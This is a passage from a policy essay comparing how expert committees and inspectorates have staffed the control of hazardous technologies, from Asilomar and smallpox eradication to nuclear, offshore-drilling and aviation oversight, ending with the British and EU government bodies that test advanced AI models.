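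Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered colleagues in his field. Eleven of them, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed a letter published in the journal *Science* in July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

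By most accounts, researchers observed the pause. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's arithmetic suggests that this was unlikely, since it takes only one optimist among many laboratories to go ahead. It helped that the field was small, that its members knew one another, and that the people asking for restraint included those best able to do the experiments. The pause was also short, so it delayed a laboratory's work by only months.

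The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg and four other scientists organised it and invited about 140 people. Most were molecular biologists, from the United States and more than a dozen other countries, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also came. The participants argued for three days, and many disliked the idea of any rules. On the third evening the lawyers explained that a researcher or university could be liable for damages after an accident, and several participants remembered this as a turning point. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone supported it the next day.

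The statement matched precautions to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or rooms kept at low pressure so that air could not flow out. It also called for researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier. It said a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, should wait. Participants could agree on these rules without settling how large the risks were, because they could relax them later if the dangers proved small.

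The Asilomar conference could not enforce its recommendations, so its effect depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The agency had already created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which first met immediately after the conference and spent more than a year turning the conference's statement into detailed rules. The NIH issued the rules in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants, so universities had a reason to comply, but compliance was voluntary for companies that took no federal money.

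Day-to-day oversight took many more people than had met at Asilomar. Every institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to set up a local committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to review experiments and check that laboratories were suitable. Each university therefore needed competent people, although most could do the job alongside their research.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After several months of hearings the residents recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Their experience, like that of Lilienthal's board, suggests that intelligent outsiders can learn enough about a technical subject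 in a few months to make reasonable decisions about it, if they have time and access to experts who disagree with one another.

Critics soon complained that the Asilomar group had been too narrow, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Leaving out weapons was a serious omission, because guidelines on laboratory containment could not have affected the Soviet weapons programme. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was secretly expanding that programme, which would try to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs.

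Berg defended the narrow agenda in later essays. He argued that the three-day conference already had too much to do, and that the safety of experiments people wanted to start at once was more urgent than uses of the technology that still seemed remote. This is a fair defence of the meeting itself, since most participants understood laboratory work but had no special competence in arms control or ethics, and a broader agenda might have produced no agreement. The argument is weaker for what came afterwards, because Asilomar's success encouraged people to treat laboratory safety as the main question. Governments could have convened other groups, with different members, to take up the questions Asilomar had left out.

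The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, tried to correct this. About 300 people came, including ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, and organisms designed to live outside the laboratory. They also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Groups of participants published separate appeals, rather than agreeing on a single set of rules as in 1975. The wider range of participants raised questions that the first meeting had ignored, but there was no equivalent of the NIH ready to turn a common answer into conditions for grants.

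### A small office and a very large workforce

The more severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, the disease was established in 31 countries and caused an estimated 10 to 15 million cases a year. An earlier campaign, begun in 1959, had relied mainly on mass vaccination and had too little money and staff.

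Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, headed the new campaign's central office in Geneva, which usually had fewer than a dozen people, including secretaries. WHO's special budget for the campaign began at about $2.4 million a year. According to the official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988) by Frank Fenner, Henderson and three colleagues, the office set standards for vaccine, had laboratories test it, and collected and published weekly reports of cases. It also sent advisers to countries that needed them and spread methods that had worked elsewhere, but it could not give orders to any health ministry.

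National governments supplied nearly all the workers. At the peak of the Indian campaign in the mid-1970s, more than 100,000 health workers searched for cases, thousands for every person in Geneva. The searches lasted about a week and covered around 100 million households. Workers carried a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. Others then revisited a sample of homes to check that the searchers had been there.

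Surveillance and containment made these searches worthwhile. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. Missionaries with two-way radios helped him find the villages where people were ill, and he vaccinated there and in places where the disease was likely to spread next. Transmission stopped long before everyone in the region had been vaccinated.

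A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. An epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so mass vaccination would have to protect more than 80 per cent of the population. If only half the people are immune, each patient still infects 2.5 others. But if a team prevents 70 per cent of those infections by finding patients quickly, isolating them and vaccinating their contacts, each patient infects only 0.75 others. A hundred cases then shrink to about six after ten rounds of infection.

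Smallpox was unusually well suited to this approach. Nearly every patient had a visible rash, the virus spread mostly through close contact and had no animal host, and vaccination could still protect people if given within a few days of exposure. Vaccinators could learn in a few minutes to use the forked needle, which held just enough vaccine for one person, so the campaign could employ huge numbers of people with little training. Fewer people had the epidemiological skill to work out where an outbreak had come from, where it would go and whether local reports were true.

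Much of that skill came from the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), a training programme at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Alexander Langmuir founded it in 1951, when the Korean War had made American officials afraid of biological attack. Young doctors and other health professionals take a short course and then spend two years investigating outbreaks under experienced supervisors. Henderson and Foege had been EIS officers, and the programme supplied many of the epidemiologists who served in West Africa and South Asia, often for a few months at a time.

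Like inspectors, EIS officers question people who did not invite them, check records and look for mistakes. Yet the programme attracted ambitious doctors, because officers did research, published their findings and could expect good careers. This partly supports the board's argument of 1946. The military draft also helped recruitment for two decades, since doctors could serve in the EIS instead of the armed forces. By the time the smallpox campaign needed experienced epidemiologists, the United States had been training them for fifteen years.

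Good advice from Geneva was not always enough. Local officials often hid smallpox cases to protect their reputations, and the first big searches in India, in 1973, found thousands of unreported cases. The disease had apparently disappeared from Bangladesh, but refugees returning home after the war brought it back in 1972. The historian Paul Greenough has described how foreign and local campaign staff in South Asia sometimes broke into homes at night and vaccinated people who resisted. The campaign's success doesn't justify everything its staff did, and such methods may have made later health workers less welcome.

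The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two thirds. Everyone who wrote the official history had worked on the campaign or on certifying its success, so they had reason to present it well. Sanjoy Bhattacharya, who has studied the Indian records, gives more credit than earlier accounts did to Indian officials and field workers. The office in Geneva could ask for their cooperation but had no power to order it.

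### Small groups that failed

The success against smallpox is weak evidence on its own that a dozen talented people can coordinate the world, because WHO failed to eradicate malaria with far more money and staff. It began the malaria campaign in 1955 and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides, and many infected people had no symptoms, so searchers could not find them by looking for a rash, as they could with smallpox. The results differed more because of the diseases than because of the wisdom of the people in charge.

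This is an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a method from the cases that remain visible. Small groups that succeed attract historians, and their members write memoirs, while most groups that fail leave a report in an archive. The famous failure of 1946 is remembered, but other failed proposals from the same period have been forgotten. Zaidi and Dafoe list seven proposals for the international control of atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, including one by the physicist Niels Bohr and the Cohen–Pasvolsky plan. None of the seven brought atomic weapons under international control.

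Histories of small expert groups can greatly overstate how often such groups succeed. Suppose 100 groups each try to control some danger and five succeed. If historians write about all five successes and only five of the 95 failures, readers will see ten cases and think half of such groups succeed, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Comparing the groups' membership would be misleading too, since the forgotten groups may have been just as able and varied as the famous ones. A fairer study would begin with a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every expert committee a government appointed in a given year, and find out what became of each.

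## Staffing rules and staffing failures in hazardous work

After a committee spends weeks or months planning how to control a technology, agencies carry out the work, most of which is routine and goes on for decades. Every year they have to decide how many people to employ. Some use a formula, some a fixed number per site and some a ratio to population. They mostly set these rules through negotiation, convenience or the judgement of experienced people, and seldom by measuring how many people it takes to prevent a disaster.

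### A formula for nuclear inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their nuclear material. According to NTI's *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (2020), a committee of nearly 50 countries drafted a model for the inspection agreements in 82 meetings, finishing in March 1971. The model, INFCIRC/153, uses a formula to limit routine inspection.

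The IAEA text measures nuclear materials in "effective kilograms" because some are much more useful for bombs than others. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, the proportion made up of isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. A tonne of uranium at 90 per cent, suitable for bombs, therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.9², or 810 effective kilograms, while a tonne at 4 per cent, typical of reactor fuel, counts as 1.6.

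In the table, E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, both measured in effective kilograms. An inspector-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector.

| Site | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
| Larger plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more |
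| Any other larger plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

A plutonium plant with E = 400 has a limit of 30 × √400 = 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days. Under the agreement, an inspector-year is 300 days, so this is two inspector-years. A plant with four times as much plutonium has a limit only twice as high. At E = 100 the formula gives 300 days, but the limit is 450 days, or 1.5 inspector-years, because that is the lowest limit allowed for such plants. Inspectors may spend less time at a plant than its limit.

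Two inspector-years at the plutonium plant, or 600 days of inspection, would take the field time of at least a dozen inspectors. An IAEA brochure describes a core group of over 275 inspectors who together spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 51 days each. Those days include travel and rest, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), so fewer are spent inspecting.

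The countries that negotiated these limits wanted protection from inspectors, so the limits do not show how much inspection is needed. *Safeguards*, a 1971 account by West Germany's delegate, Ungerer, lists the maximum among the guarantees against "undue interference" in nuclear industry and research. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside him, wondered whether the paragraphs on the frequency of inspection would have come out differently with more time for discussion. The formula contains no estimate of the chance that inspectors would catch a thief or a cheating government. The agreement requires the agency to keep routine inspection to the minimum that works, and allows special inspections beyond the limit when a country's explanations are inadequate.

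The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that its staff spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023. It says elsewhere that they covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, which works out to about 11 days per site. There was roughly one inspector for every five sites, but inspectors are a minority of the people involved. According to an IAEA leaflet, 918 staff and contractors took part in 2018, including people who analyse samples, maintain cameras and study satellite images.

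The number of IAEA field visits has hardly changed since 2018, although the agency has more material to watch. It made 3,011 visits in 2018 and nearly 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The number of satellite images it bought rose from 1,768 in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025. The images may have helped with some of the extra work, but they cannot replace measuring the plutonium in a tank.

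The most serious failure of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) resulted from its inspectors' limited access, which more inspectors would not have solved. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspectors had a right to see only agreed points and records. In 1997 the agency adopted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Its work is still limited by a lack of authority. For 2024 it could reach no conclusion about 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, because they still had an old form of agreement that exempts them from most checks.

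### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a fixed number of inspectors per site. Its inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In 1974 the government began a trial in which two inspectors lived near the plants they inspected and covered four sites between them. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and sent out the first 20 permanent resident inspectors in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

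In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Even if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had assigned a resident inspector to the plant, that inspector would probably have been asleep at home. But one of the NRC's own inspectors had already warned it. James Creswell had spent more than a year pressing the agency to take a similar incident at an Ohio plant seriously, and he took his concerns to two of its commissioners six days before the accident.

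The Three Mile Island accident made the resident inspector programme grow faster, but at first it also took staff away. The NRC had aimed to have 49 inspectors living near their sites by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, partly because others were busy with the accident. It planned to have 157 a year later. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

According to *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), Congress worried in 1980 that one resident inspector might not know enough about everything that happens at a nuclear plant, and that an inspector who saw the same employees every day might lose objectivity. The NRC responded by requiring at least two residents at every operating site, among other measures. From 1988 it assigned one more resident than the number of reactors, so a site with two reactors had three.

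In 1999 Travers, the agency's senior manager, proposed two resident inspectors for sites with one or two reactors and three for sites with three. Plants had become more reliable, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from 5.28 per reactor in 1985 to 0.49 in 1998, and managers wanted to send inspectors where they were most needed. Three commissioners approved the change, one opposed it for the time being, and one supported only part of it (NRC voting record). Each operating plant must now have at least two residents, a minimum that the NRC (2026) confirmed in March.

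A second resident can cover holidays and training, and gives the first someone knowledgeable to discuss a suspected fault with. Workload alone would not obviously justify two residents. The standard inspection programme takes 2,012 hours a year at a site with two reactors, according to King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. That is about one person's working year, and specialists from the regional offices do part of the work.

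The NRC also tries to keep its resident inspectors competent and independent. In 2022, when it had about 150 residents, the NRC said that candidates had to satisfy a board of at least three examiners. The agency discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees and moves them after at most seven years. The limit used to be five years, and the NRC (1997) described the choice of limit as a balance between objectivity and experience.

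Inspectors who are at a plant every day can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. Creswell had worried about the same plant in the 1970s.

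In March 2026 the commission approved a cut of about 38 per cent in standard inspection hours. If the cut fell evenly, the 2,012 hours would drop to about 1,250. King argues that the cut is justified because serious findings have been about 70 per cent less frequent since 2015 and emergency shutdowns, despite a slight recent rise, have halved since the early 2000s. But inspections may have contributed to this record, so it doesn't show that plants would remain as safe with fewer inspections. The president had also ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, so safety data were not the only reason for the change.

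The minimum of two resident inspectors per plant remains, but counting inspectors would not reveal how their job and the agency's oversight are changing. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memorandum that records the decision, says residents will take over some work from regional specialists and need training for it, while the agency moves resources from oversight to licensing. It also orders a review of the combined effects. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises a separate decision to phase out agency-led mock terrorist attacks.

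### One field epidemiologist per 200,000 people

Field epidemiologists investigate outbreaks where they happen, and many countries train them in programmes modelled on the American Epidemic Intelligence Service. The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments that began in 2014, called for at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. The World Health Organization then included this target in the scheme that outside experts have used since 2016 to evaluate how well countries can handle epidemics.

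The target of one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people came from the experience of public health programme managers. No study had shown that countries that meet it stop outbreaks sooner than countries with half as many epidemiologists. *One Field Epidemiologist per 200,000 Population*, a 2020 article by Seymour Williams and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, described the target's origin and limitations and proposed ways to improve it.

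One weakness of the target is that the need for epidemiologists doesn't rise in proportion to population. An island state of 200,000 people would meet the target with one epidemiologist, who could not be on call every day of the year. A country with poor roads and frequent outbreaks needs more epidemiologists than a richer country with the same population. The target also doesn't cover laboratories and vehicles, without which an epidemiologist may be unable to confirm an outbreak or reach it.

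The result depends heavily on who counts as trained. The full programme takes two years, but a shorter course for local health workers takes about three months. A government that counts graduates of both can approach the target quickly, while one that counts only two-year graduates may look unprepared even if it has a strong health system. Japan would need about 625 field epidemiologists for its 125 million people, but its national programme produced fewer than a hundred graduates in its first two decades. Many other Japanese officials investigate outbreaks, and they could be counted under the target's phrase "or equivalent".

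Many poorer countries are well below the target on any count, while the United States far exceeds it. A survey by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists found that US state health departments employed about 4,100 epidemiologists in 2021, compared with the roughly 1,660 the ratio would require. Yet the departments said they needed about 2,200 more to provide basic services. They had an interest in asking for more staff, and not all their epidemiologists investigate outbreaks. Even so, the ratio is better understood as a minimum for countries with very few epidemiologists to aim for than as an estimate of what a country needs.

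### Rickover's nuclear navy

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme from 1949 to 1982, cared more about the quality of his people than about staffing ratios. His engineers questioned each officer candidate on technical subjects, and Rickover then interviewed the candidate himself. He interviewed more than 14,000 recent graduates over his career. Some had to sit on a chair with shortened front legs, so that they kept sliding forward. He asked Jimmy Carter, the future president, whether he had always done his best at the naval academy, and when Carter admitted that he had not, Rickover asked him why.

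Officers who passed spent about six months in the classroom studying subjects such as reactor physics and chemistry, and another six operating a reactor on land. On board ship they had to qualify again for each job. Experienced colleagues signed off each skill, and the officer then took written and oral examinations. To become a ship's chief engineer, an officer had to pass a further examination at Rickover's headquarters. Outside examiners visited each ship about once a year and staged faults for the crew to deal with.

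Rickover also wanted one identifiable person to be responsible for each decision. Captains wrote to him personally about problems with their reactors. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, so nobody there could soften their reports first. He went on the first sea trials of most nuclear ships, which gave him a personal interest in whether their reactors were safe.

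The programme reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or the environment. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with a total of 228 people aboard, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss. *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during a flood, however, leaving the boat without enough power to reach the surface. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster.

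The naval record alone is weaker evidence than it appears. In about 5,000 reactor-years, American commercial plants have had one accident that melted much of a large reactor's core, at Three Mile Island. At the same rate, the expected number of such accidents in 7,000 naval reactor-years would be 1.4, and the chance of having none would be e^−1.4, or about one in four. The comparison with the Soviet navy is stronger evidence. It had a similarly large nuclear fleet and several fatal reactor accidents, including a coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people.

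Better training was only one difference between the two navies. Soviet leaders hurried submarines into service to catch up with the Americans, while Rickover could delay a ship. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so he had a say over the design and operation of the reactors. Congress protected him when admirals wanted him to retire. He had one customer and used mostly one basic type of reactor, which made standard training possible. Few regulators have so much control over the technology they oversee or keep the same leader for 33 years.

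This evidence can't show which parts of the system mattered. The rejected candidates never ran a naval reactor, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse, and the odd chairs may have contributed nothing. The case for the schooling and repeated examinations is stronger, because examiners could see whether a crew handled a staged fault correctly.

Good training also did not always carry over to another setting. All four operators on duty at Three Mile Island had served in the nuclear navy, where they had learned not to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill with water. When its gauge showed the water rising, they cut back the emergency cooling, although the reactor was losing water through the stuck valve. They were applying their naval training in a much larger plant, with a confusing control room and without the rest of Rickover's system.

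Rickover insisted on personal responsibility but still had conflicts of interest. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts over sixteen years from General Dynamics, which built his submarines. Rickover said the gifts had never influenced his decisions. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating at one of the programme's reactor training sites, which shows that examinations need supervision too.

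### Offshore inspectors before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and killed eleven people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) was responsible for offshore safety. A review board appointed by the department reported in September 2010 that MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with five for 23 in the Pacific. The table compares these ratios with those for nuclear inspection.

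| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Sites | Sites per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, early 2020s | over 275 | over 1,300 | about 5 |
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | at least 2 at each | each plant | 0.5 or fewer |
| MMS, Pacific | 5 | 23 | about 5 |
| MMS, Gulf of Mexico | 55 | about 3,000 | about 54 |

The inspectors counted in these ratios do quite different jobs. An IAEA inspector may count sealed containers once a year, while a resident inspector watches a plant day to day. Many Gulf facilities were small platforms that needed much less attention than a rig drilling in deep water. So a government deciding how many people a new regulator needs, as the European Union had to do for its AI Office, cannot borrow a ratio without first comparing what the inspectors do at each site.

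Still, the Gulf had too few inspectors. The law required them to visit each facility at least once a year. An inspector with 54 facilities and about 220 working days had about four days for each, before allowing for paperwork, repeat visits and days when helicopters could not fly. MMS also had no formal certification for inspectors, and almost half of those the board surveyed thought they had not received enough training.

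MMS also had conflicts of interest. It collected billions of dollars a year in payments for offshore oil and gas, so it depended for revenue on the drilling it policed. Investigators found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it, and reported no violations.

But more inspectors, or more honest ones, would not have been enough to prevent this accident. An inspector visited the rig on 1 April and found nothing wrong. On the evening of the explosion, the crew reduced the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the cement was not holding, but the crew explained the reading away and carried on. MMS rules did not require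 this test or define a passing result, so an inspector standing beside the crew would have had no rule to enforce. The agency had also wanted companies to adopt systematic safety management plans for years, but it left them voluntary after the industry objected.

To address these causes, the government moved revenue collection to another office in 2010, split leasing from safety enforcement in 2011, and made the safety plans compulsory. Hiring was harder to fix. In 2014 Congress's audit office found that the new agencies still struggled to recruit and keep inspectors and engineers, mainly because oil companies paid more. The planners of 1946 who doubted that inspection would attract able people were partly right in this case, although pay was a bigger obstacle than the dullness of the work.

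### Boeing employees checking Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could make findings on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

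The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency needed delegation, because doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also draws on the knowledge of an aircraft's designers, who usually know it best, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. But the FAA delegated more and more of the MAX's certification, from 28 of 87 plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

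More FAA engineers might have helped with Boeing's MCAS software by asking more questions, but they would still have depended on Boeing for the answers. Late in development, Boeing increased the amount the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA engineers responsible for certifying it did not fully understand the change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

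The employees who made findings for the FAA also had a conflict of interest, because Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 survey obtained by the US House transportation committee, 39 per cent of respondents described possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. Adding more such employees would not have removed the pressure. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that addresses it more directly by requiring the FAA to approve each employee and banning interference with their work.

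FAA specialists sometimes had the necessary competence but lacked the authority to act on it. Several objected that the MAX's rudder cables were not well enough protected if an engine broke apart, but their managers sided with Boeing. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Managers let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. Doubling the number of specialists would have made little difference, because the decision rested with their managers.

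More inspectors could plausibly have prevented a later accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. An inspector beside the aircraft at the right moment could have seen that the bolts were missing, though factory inspections would not have revealed the danger in MCAS. After the accident, the FAA sent more inspectors to the factories.

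## Government AI bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States

Since 2023 Britain, the European Union and the United States have each set up a government body to examine the most capable AI models. All three need people who know how developers train these models and can find out what the models can do. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than any ministry can. The three bodies differ in funding, legal powers and political support, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether a regulator benefits more from extra staff or extra authority.

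### The AI Security Institute in Britain

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, when, by his account, the responsible ministry employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer.

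It grew this fast partly by hiring experienced people instead of training beginners. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had led a team at OpenAI.

The government also let the institute pay more than normal civil-service rates. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, much of it as an allowance on top of the standard salary. It can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, whereas most British civil-service jobs are open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. Hogarth told Transformer that the institute was meant to work like "great startups within government".

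Even £145,000 is far less than leading AI companies offer technical staff, who can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, so the AI Security Institute's recruits presumably wanted something besides money. The institute advertises access to leading models before their release, whereas a researcher at one company rarely gets to examine a rival's unreleased model. It also advertises priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion and support from the prime minister's office.

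The institute has kept growing. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute receives £66 million a year and can also draw on more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over four years, for example, that would raise its annual budget by almost half.

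The institute has no power to make a company do anything. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

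Despite this, companies and ministers pay attention to the institute. OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. In September 2026 Leung, its chief technology officer and an adviser to the previous prime minister, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute has worked under prime ministers from both main parties.

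The AI Security Institute's most visible intervention came in November 2026, when its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

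Burnham cited the letter in evidence to a parliamentary committee and had it published the same day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows that he could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help with testing. A company that disliked the institute's findings could still release its model, or stop sharing models with it before release.

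### Why the EU AI Office hires slowly

The European Union, by contrast, started with a law, the AI Act of 2024. It sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, and separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. EU countries had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27.

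In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that some months into 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

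Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. That is good pay in most professions, but the Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to raise it for someone with an offer from an AI company. Britain's technical posts paid up to about $195,000 before tax, at the exchange rate at the time.

The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens. That rules out most researchers at the leading American companies, as well as British researchers, though London has one of Europe's largest concentrations of AI researchers. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, knew of no formal rule about balancing the 27 nationalities but thought there was an unspoken political wish to do so. To illustrate how such conditions shrink the pool, using invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people in the world could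 do a particular job. If 15 per cent are EU citizens, and a fifth of those would move to Brussels at the pay on offer, 30 candidates remain. If the job were open to all nationalities and a fifth would still accept, there would be 200.

The office has few applicants and loses some of them because it hires slowly. Hiring takes several months, and applicants accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant in September 2025. By the end of July 2026, Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had been appointed chief scientific adviser. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

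The Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. The site disclosed this in its article. The institute wants a stronger AI Office, so it has reason to stress the office's shortage of staff. However, a member of the European Parliament and two specialists from elsewhere described much the same problems, and Virkkunen's own figures suggest that the office missed its hiring target.

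Despite slow hiring, the safety unit has recruited people from Google and the British institute. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. A law that applies to every developer selling in Europe may attract people who want their findings to have consequences.

### How many supervisors the EU needs

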